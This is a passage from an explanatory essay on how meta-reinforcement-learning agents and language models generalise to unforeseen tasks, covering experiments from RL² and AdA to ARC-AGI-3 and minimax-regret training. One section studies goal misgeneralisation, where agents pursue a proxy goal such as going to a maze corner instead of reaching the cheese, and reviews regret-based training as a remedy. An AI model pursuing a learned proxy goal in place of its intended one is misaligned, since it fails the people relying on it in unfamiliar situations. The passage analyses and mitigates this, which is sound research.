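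A score of 1 means that the agent ended up as good as one trained from scratch on the test task. A score of 0 means that it was no better than an untrained network. The researchers tested RL² and VariBAD both with fixed weights and with further training on the test task:

| Method | Find the goal | Find the goal, reward only nearby | New running speed | Speed to direction | Cheetah to ant, or ant to cheetah |
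|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RL², further training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, further training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

With fixed weights, the agents that adapt through memory performed barely better than an untrained network, and in the simplest setting they performed worse. The reward in that setting showed at every step how far away the goal was, so the agents had plenty of evidence but could not use it. These results are averages over many pairs of training and test sets, but the agents could partly handle small changes in running speed.

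When the reward appeared only near the goal, the agents often got no useful evidence. A VariBAD agent trained with goals on the left followed a fixed path to the left even when the goal was on the right. The Bayesian account would predict this, since the agent had no hypothesis in which the goal was on the right. MAML could change its weights, but it failed too, because it explored only the region where it had found goals in training and so never received a reward to learn from. Further training helped VariBAD partly by accident, because the changes to its weights made it wander, sometimes towards the goal.

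These agents could eventually learn the new tasks with further training, but this took between 2 million and 10 million steps, while adapting through memory takes them only a few episodes. In the simplest setting, RL² and VariBAD usually took longer to reach their best performance than an agent trained from scratch. Somebody also has to decide when to start updating the weights, because performance sometimes dipped when Xiong and colleagues updated them on familiar tasks as well.

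### Learning the tasks without learning the rule

An agent can do well on its training tasks without learning the rule that generated them. Kumar and colleagues tested this with grid tasks in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020). They generated one set from simple, combinable rules and a second set, with similar statistical complexity, without using those rules directly.

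People did better on the rule-based tasks, whereas recurrent agents did better on the other set. The agents were trained with the method that Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues had introduced. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these agents lack a bias towards learning simple compositional rules.

This experiment compares how easily people and agents learn two kinds of task, so it does not directly measure performance outside the training distribution. It is still relevant, because two agents that earn the same reward in training could perform differently on new tasks. Suppose that the rewarded squares in every training task form a straight line. An agent that has learned this rule could use it on a larger grid, while an agent that has learned which squares tend to be rewarded together might have to learn the larger grid from scratch. The result comes from small networks in 2020,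 and it does not show that larger agents or other architectures would have the same difficulty.

### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) tested the method on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, training an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about what objects do. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they disappear and a purple cube appears. The designers could hide some or all of the rules, which the agent then had to discover by experiment.

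The team sampled a training pool of 25 billion tasks from more than 10^40 possible ones, and a curriculum selected tasks from the pool that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. In each training episode, the agent had one to six trials at the same task. The world reset after every trial, but the agent kept its memory.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks sampled from the training distribution and on 58 hand-written tasks, 30 for one player and 28 for two. They made sure that none of these tasks was in the training set. That does not put them outside the training distribution, because the 1,000 were sampled from it and the hand-written tasks use the same kinds of goals, objects and rules.

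With more trials, AdA's final score improved on more than 80 per cent of the sampled single-player tasks. It kept improving with up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as in any training episode. On a typical hand-written task, it tried different pairs of objects until it found one that worked, then reached the goal faster in later trials. On the 30 single-player tasks, AdA's median score rose about as quickly with practice as that of human players. The comparison of absolute scores is less certain because the human players reported lag.

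AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve. In one of them, Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object to move another. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in the simulated world. This failure fits the theory, in which tasks with little prior weight have almost no effect on training.

Increasing the training pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks also improved performance on the test tasks for agents of the same size. The gain was largest on the tasks where agents scored lowest, and the larger of the two networks benefited more.

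AdA is good evidence that memory-based meta-learning can work in a large and varied world. For unfamiliar tasks, it supports the narrower claim that an agent can handle new combinations of familiar kinds of rules and objects. The experiment doesn't show how AdA would perform in a world with other kinds of rules.

### More recent in-context reinforcement learning

Later agents cover more kinds of environment. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) extends the Decision-Pretrained Transformer of Lee and colleagues to hundreds of tasks from several domains. It reports clear gains on held-out tasks and notes that even multi-domain versions of Algorithm Distillation had generalised to unseen tasks only to a limited extent.

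Polubarov and colleagues chose a training method that still allows the agent to be interpreted as a posterior sampler. If the agent were literally a posterior sampler, it would do poorly on held-out tasks, because it would always act as if it were in one of its training tasks. If it does better than that, its effective prior may be broader than its task prior, as in the regression experiments, or the held-out tasks may be so similar to training tasks that the best actions are nearly the same.

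*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* replaces numerical rewards with preferences, which indicate only which of two options is better, both in training and on the new task. Its agents performed about as well on unseen slot-machine, navigation and control tasks as agents trained with full rewards, so adapting to an unseen task doesn't require numerical rewards.

Some researchers treat it as established that trained agents can generalise outside the training distribution. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this generalisation remarkable and warns that researchers have overlooked its safety. The warning is reasonable whichever account of generalisation is right, because an agent that learns an unfamiliar task by trial and error can do damage before it learns what to avoid.

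Agents with fixed weights improve as they gain experience of test tasks, which can be very different from their training tasks. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that memorised solutions could not explain this improvement, so the only plausible explanation is that the network runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm internally.

The argument leaves out that an agent can also improve on a new task by working out which familiar task it most resembles. Suppose the two-coin agent from earlier meets a coin with a bias of 0.9. As it becomes sure that it has the 0.8 coin, its average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.36 nats per toss, close to the 0.33 nats of a forecaster who knows the true bias. The agent would improve rapidly on an out-of-distribution task without learning anything that was not already in its prior.

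To rule this out, researchers need to compare the agent's performance with the best it could achieve by treating the new task as a familiar one. Goddard and colleagues could do this because they knew the training distribution and could calculate how close its nearest member was to the new task. For an agent trained on hundreds of control tasks, it is much harder to say which training task is nearest and how well its solution would work on the new one.

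### Games without instructions

The most open-ended test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games for people and AI systems. The games come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. This resembles the situation that memory-based meta-learning describes, although the players are now mostly language models.

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose quickly in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the best AI system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent. In the paper's April revision, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the foundation reported on its page *Claude Opus 5* that this model had scored 30.16 per cent.

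The latest results, from September, depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it can remember. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, the same for every provider | 62.7 per cent |
| Provider Adapter harness, with context-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9 per cent |

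The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare models. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark fits only the other score, which is 37 points higher. The model was the same in both tests, so the gap shows that the ability to adapt depends on both the model and its harness. This is consistent with the Bayesian account, because an agent can update only on the part of its history that it can still use.

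These scores are strong evidence that current systems can work out a game's rules without being told them. They do not show that the games are out of distribution, because the developers have not disclosed what their models trained on. ARC Prize ran these tests on unpublished games, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. But a developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games, in which case the test games would be new samples from a distribution the model had trained on, like AdA's 1,000 sampled tasks.

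The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent could therefore have at least two causes. The newer models may be better at learning unfamiliar games, or their training may have covered more games of this kind. Both would make the models more useful, but they lead to different predictions about a game unlike any in training. To distinguish between them, outsiders would need to know the training data well enough to choose games that differ from it in known ways, as Goddard and colleagues did with vectors on a sphere.

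## Which training methods make agents more robust to unforeseen tasks?

Ordinary meta-training maximises the average return over the training tasks, so rare tasks have little influence on what an agent learns, and tasks missing from training have none. Developers can change this objective to give more weight to the tasks the agent performs worst on. They can also train the agent with many priors instead of one, or give it another way to adapt when its memory fails.

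### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

One way to train an agent for the worst case is to maximise its lowest return over a set of tasks. This rule is called *minimax return*, though decision theorists usually call it maximin. *Minimax regret* instead minimises the agent's largest regret, which is its shortfall from the best achievable return. Neither rule depends on how common the tasks are.

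The two-arm game shows how the rules can disagree. Arm A again pays 0.6 points per step on average, but arm B's fixed payout can now be 1, 0.7 or 0. Over 100 steps, two policies earn the following:

| Policy | B pays 1 | B pays 0.7 | B pays 0 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| B first, then the better arm | 100 | 70 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 0.6 |

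Under minimax return, the agent always chooses A, because trying B could lower its return by 0.6 points in the last task. Under minimax regret, it tries B, because it could miss out on 40 points by never doing so. In the earlier case, where B was good in one task in 100, trying B lowers the average return on the original tasks by only about 0.2 points per task. If a bad B ended the episode, the largest regret from trying B would be 60 points, so the agent would choose A under minimax regret too.

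In Bayesian terms, minimax regret replaces the task prior with one chosen by an adversary. The adversary picks the distribution of tasks on which the agent has the highest expected regret, and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected regret on that distribution. If neither can improve, the agent's policy is Bayes-optimal with the adversary's distribution as the prior.

### Letting an adversary design the tasks

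In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) turned this game into a training method called *unsupervised environment design*. Developers supply a simulator with adjustable features, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses settings that suit the agent's current ability.

An adversary that only wants to lower the agent's return can build a maze whose goal nobody can reach, which teaches the agent nothing. The regret in such a maze is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to build it. To calculate regret, however, the algorithm has to know the best achievable return. The method of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent:

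1. The adversary, a neural network, places the agent, the goal and the obstacles.
2. The agent in training and the second agent each make several attempts at the maze.
3. The algorithm subtracts the first agent's average return from the second agent's best return to estimate the regret.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the first agent to reduce this estimate, and the adversary and the second agent to increase it.

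The mazes gradually get harder. Suppose faster solutions earn more, so the second agent earns 0.9 in a short maze and 0.5 in a long one, while the first agent fails in both. The short maze gives the higher regret, so the adversary tends to choose it until the first agent can solve it.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the first agent learns a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the second agent jointly do as well as they can. They acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge.

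"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" reports tests of agents on hand-designed mazes. Agents trained by all the methods coped with simple layouts. In a labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, agents trained to maximise their lowest return in 10 per cent, and agents trained on random mazes in none. In another difficult maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the others in none.

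Randomly placed walls are very unlikely to form mazes like these, so the results mainly concern rare tasks. PAIRED also requires training three networks instead of one. An adversary that changes how often a hidden feature occurs can also teach the agent false expectations, as in the icy-road example of Jiang and colleagues.

### Averaging over the hardest tasks

A less extreme objective is the average return over the worst fraction of tasks, called the *conditional value at risk*. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks. One policy scores 100 points in eight of them and 10 in the other two, while another scores 70 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 82 points against 70, but over the worst fifth of tasks it averages 10 and the second averages 70.

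Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues (2023) apply this objective to meta-reinforcement learning in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*. Their algorithm learns which tasks are hard for the agent and samples them more often. An obvious alternative is to sample many tasks and learn only from those with the lowest returns, but this throws away most of the data. Greenberg and colleagues report more robust returns on navigation and simulated control tasks.

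In Bayesian terms, the algorithm moves prior weight from easy tasks to hard ones within the same support. This helps with hard tasks that are rare in training, but not with tasks that are absent from it. Like minimax return, the objective can also concentrate training on tasks in which no policy does well.

### Rare levels that reveal the wrong goal

Minimax regret may also help against the kind of goal misgeneralisation seen in CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "get the cheese".

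Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels and elsewhere in the rest, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce this mouse, which could fail in every level where the cheese is elsewhere.

Under minimax regret, the adversary can fill training with levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the mouse's mistake is no longer rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret loses at most 0.01 points on average under any distribution over the same levels. In theory, then, the agent gains robustness with almost no loss on the original training distribution. The result assumes the agent can see the whole level. If something relevant is hidden, some regret may be unavoidable,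 and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

They tested this in three small worlds. In one the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. The third has keys and chests, like the game used by Langosco and colleagues. They compared training on random levels with two regret-based methods:

- *Robust prioritised level replay* samples levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on the levels it keeps.
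- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps, which gives it more high-regret levels to choose from.

Agents trained on random levels kept pursuing the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds until about 10 per cent of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish world, about 1 per cent was enough. Regret-based training needed fewer such levels in most cases. In the corner world, every regret-based version succeeded with 1 per cent. When ACCEL had access to the exact best return for every level, it was robust in all three worlds even when only 1 training level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

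The exact best return is rarely available outside small simulations. Without it, the researchers used the highest return the agent had achieved in a level, which can hide the agent's failures. Suppose a level has three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. In the key world, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than training on random levels.

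Replay also cannot find a revealing level if the level generator never produces one. ACCEL succeeded in this case only when its edits could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. Both methods also need a reward that favours the intended goal in these unusual levels, and a designer who didn't foresee the levels may not have provided one.

### Inferring the prior as well as the task

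An agent can learn which assumptions apply instead of preparing for the worst task under a fixed set of assumptions. Suppose one mint makes coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another makes coins that are nearly fair. An agent that has seen many tosses of 20 coins from the same mint can infer which mint made them and start on the next coin with the right prior. This is *hierarchical* Bayesian inference, in which the agent has a prior over priors.

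Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, train a transformer to do this:

1. Draw a prior from a family, such as normal distributions with different means.
2. Draw 21 tasks from that prior and generate a dataset of 50 examples from each.
3. Let the transformer read 20 of the datasets, then predict the outputs in the last one.
4. Train it on the log loss of the predictions for the last dataset.

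After training, a user can change the transformer's prior by giving it different earlier datasets, without changing its weights.

In one experiment, each task is described by eight numbers, which determine the probability that an input gets the label 1. In training, the mean of these numbers varied between −8 and 8 from one prior to another. Zhu and colleagues compared the transformer with a slow sampling method that approximates exact hierarchical inference and is told the family of priors and this range. The table gives the average divergence from the forecasts of a Bayesian who knows the correct prior, in thousandths of a nat, after 20 examples of the new task:

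| Mean of the test prior | Hierarchical inference by sampling | Transformer with earlier datasets | Transformer without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 37.0 |
| 10 (outside the training range) | 5.6 | 3.7 | 62.7 |

Outside the training range, the transformer came closer to the correct forecasts than the sampling method did, perhaps because the sampling method cannot consider a mean above 8. The researchers also checked whether the transformer treated all the datasets as evidence about a single task. Its forecasts were much closer to those of the Bayesian with the correct prior than to the forecasts this mistake would produce.

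The transformer's ability to extrapolate was limited. In another experiment, the priors were Student's *t* distributions, which produce extreme values more often as a parameter ν gets smaller. A transformer trained only with ν at about 20 still did well when ν was about 2.7. It did badly when ν was 1 or less, where the distribution has no mean, unless training included priors with more extreme values. Hierarchical inference failed in almost the same pattern, so the assumptions that help the transformer generalise also seem to limit it.

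More evidence about the prior could make the forecasts worse. One transformer trained with up to ten earlier datasets had a divergence of 0.0014 nats when given ten and 0.029 nats when given 15, although hierarchical inference improved slightly with the extra datasets. Zhu and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to inputs longer than any in training.

Giving the transformer earlier datasets can make its predictions much worse when the relation between past and present tasks changes. In a test on European temperatures, each dataset covered a small region over 18 hours, and the transformer could also use two others from the same region at different times. When training covered the whole year, the extra datasets reduced the log loss per prediction from −2.02 to −2.33. (The log loss can be negative here because temperature is continuous.) When training covered only the first half of the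 year and the test used the second half, they raised it from −0.39 to 7.13. A version that ignored the order of the extra datasets was less badly affected, but it also did better without them.

### Learning what to do without task rewards

When an agent's memory fails on a new task, further training can help. Xiong and colleagues found that gradient updates recovered much of the lost performance but took millions of steps. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for the agent to adapt without changing its weights.

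They start from a *behaviour foundation model*, which practises without task rewards and learns to pursue many possible ones. A neural network describes each state s by a list of features φ(s), and the model learns a policy for rewards of the form

r(s) = φ(s)·z

where z is a list of weights that says how much each feature is worth. In a new task, the agent records the rewards it receives in different states and estimates z from them. It then follows the policy it has already learned for that z.

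The agent estimates z with Bayes' rule for linear regression and acts by Thompson sampling from the posterior. It differs from an ordinary meta-trained agent, which expects rewards like those in its training tasks, because its prior covers every reward that is a weighted sum of the learned features.

Behaviour foundation models usually learn in a single environment, and Grigsby and colleagues found that they failed when training covered several. Their method, MetaBFM, adds a memory for inferring how the current environment works. It also learns from task rewards, when available, and from a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. At test time, the user can have the agent follow rewards as an ordinary meta-trained agent would, infer z, explore, or blend these modes.

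One test of MetaBFM resembles the circle experiment of Xiong and colleagues, in which an agent has to find a goal on the edge of a circle, but adds a hidden wind that pushes the agent off course. Training included winds in all directions but no goals in the upper-left quarter. MetaBFM nearly matched an ordinary meta-trained agent on goals in the other three quarters. On goals in the excluded quarter, MetaBFM did much better than that agent when it inferred z, and it kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although training had allowed only three per task.

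Training goals never appeared in the excluded quarter, but the agent could still go there. This probably explains much of the success, because the agent could learn how to reach places that had never contained a goal.

Grigsby and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated walking robot, which they trained in 10,000 variations of its body and surroundings but rewarded only for walking forwards. When they instead rewarded walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, the ordinary meta-trained agent failed to respond. MetaBFM gradually learned all three by inferring z. However, it was noticeably worse than the ordinary agent at walking forwards while inferring z, and matched it only by switching to following rewards.

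In a harder test, MetaBFM trained on 45 kinds of robot-arm manipulation and then had almost no success on five new kinds in either mode. It could learn to move the arm to a new hidden target, but the researchers had placed the targets near positions it had reached while exploring. These results came from a single training run. Grigsby and colleagues also point out that somebody has to choose the mode, which may require trial tasks or a switching rule that the agent doesn't yet have.

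### Training language models to explore

*Beyond Markovian* proposed treating a language model's reasoning as a Bayes-adaptive problem, in which a failed attempt is useful evidence. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn a similar idea into a training method in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They divide the model's reasoning into segments and estimate, after each one, how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it had to finish from there. The model receives a reward for the correct answer and a bonus for each segment that increases this probability. For example, if the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, stays there and then rises to 0.9, the three segments earn bonuses of 0.3, 0 and 0.4. A reward for the final answer alone would give the unproductive middle segment as much credit as the others.

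This bonus encourages the model to have low regret however long it is allowed to think. Qu and colleagues report that it solves mathematics problems more accurately, and uses text more efficiently, than a model trained on final answers alone. The estimates add computation to training, because the model has to try finishing the same solution from several points. The training problems were also mathematical, so the gains are better evidence of generalisation to new problems of a familiar kind than of generalisation to unforeseen tasks.

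Games that require the model to gather information provide more direct evidence of transfer. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes language models on several groups of text-based games, such as guessing games in which the player has to choose informative questions. The training makes the models' more successful attempts more likely relative to their less successful ones. The models also improved on groups of games left out of training, without further changes to their weights.

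*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies the approach of RL² more directly. The model attempts the same task several times and, between attempts, writes down what it has learned. An early attempt gets credit for success in a later one, so the model can use it to explore. Models trained this way did better than ordinarily trained ones on harder versions of their training tasks and on some unseen tasks. The approach requires tasks that the agent can attempt more than once, which rules out many tasks where a first mistake has serious consequences.

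In both studies, the unseen tasks are still text-based and reward the same general habits of asking, testing and remembering. As with ARC-AGI-3, it is hard to say how unfamiliar these tasks are to a language model.

### The choice that remains

In all of these methods, researchers choose a set of tasks or make assumptions about them before training. The adversary in PAIRED can build only the environments its simulator allows. Zhu and colleagues choose a family of priors, and Grigsby and colleagues assume that the agent's features can describe the new reward. When a language model learns to explore, its success on new tasks depends on whether they reward the kinds of exploration it has practised.

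A designer cannot avoid this choice by preparing for everything. Suppose a forecaster must minimise its worst-case log loss over all sequences of n coin tosses, with no assumptions about where the sequence comes from. Its probabilities for the 2^n possible sequences must add up to 1, so at least one sequence gets a probability of no more than 2^−n, which means a loss of at least n bits. To keep the loss to n bits for every sequence, the forecaster must give heads a probability of 0.5 at every toss, even after a thousand heads in a row, so it learns nothing from the tosses.
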